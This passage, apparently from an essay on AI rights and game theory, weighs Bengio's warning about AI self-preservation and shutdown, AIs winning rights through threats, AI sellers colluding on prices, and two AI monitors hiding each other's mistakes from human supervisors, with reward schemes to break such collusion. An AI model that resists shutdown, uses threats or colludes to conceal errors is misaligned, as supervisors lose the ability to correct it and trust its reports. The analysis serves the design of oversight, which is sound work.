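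The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio objects to AI rights in general. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose* quotes a Guardian interview in which he warns that AI systems already show signs of self-preservation in experiments and that rights would eventually mean "we're not allowed to shut them down." The article replies that human rights law has always balanced the rights of different groups, so one group can gain rights without another losing all of its own. Salib and Goldstein expect people to override AI rights after a failed takeover. But the more readily people would do this, the less an AI can rely on those rights to protect it.

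*Consider granting AIs freedom* goes further and suggests giving AI agents the autonomy they ask for, including ownership of themselves. It concedes that granting rights in response to signs of conflicting goals looks risky. Such a policy could also reward an AI for making threats. Granting rights before any threat, as Salib and Goldstein prefer, avoids this problem.

### Cooperation at outsiders' expense

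Even if trade gave AIs a reason to stay at peace with humans, AIs could still cooperate with one another at humans' expense. Loyalty and forgiveness make a group work better whether it is a rescue team or a price-fixing cartel. The pricing algorithms that learned to end their price wars cooperated with each other, and their customers paid higher prices as a result. So a moral judgment of cooperation has to include its effects on people outside the group.

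Whether humans should want AIs to forgive one another depends on who suffers from a feud. If two AIs that run neighboring power grids stop sharing electricity after a lapse, people lose power, and more forgiveness would help them. But customers benefit when two AI sellers stop colluding to keep prices high, so more forgiveness would hurt them. At a 1% error rate, each seller would charge the high price half the time under tit for tat, and 97% of the time if both forgave one-third of defections.

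A similar problem arises when one AI monitors another. Suppose two AIs regularly check each other's work and can each gain by hiding the other's mistakes from their human supervisors. Between the two AIs, hiding a mistake is cooperation and reporting it is defection. If one AI forgives the other for reporting a mistake, the two can soon go back to hiding mistakes, so humans would be safer if the report ended the arrangement permanently.

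Supervisors could make such arrangements harder to sustain by rewarding reports. With the conventional payoffs, an AI gets 5 points for reporting a partner that covers for it. In an endless game without errors, if the reward adds just 1 point, the arrangement can't last if either AI forgives even occasionally, because its partner would do better by alternating between reporting and covering up. Breaking up two AIs that use grim trigger takes a much larger reward, 16 points when δ is 0.9, though a single accidental report would also end their arrangement.

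These rewards work only if each AI cares about its own payoff. Salib and Goldstein note that copies with identical goals may act as a single decision-maker if they can coordinate. A copy has no reason to betray another for a reward if that would set back their shared goal. Supervisors who want honest reports therefore have a reason to choose a monitor whose goals differ from those of the AI it checks.
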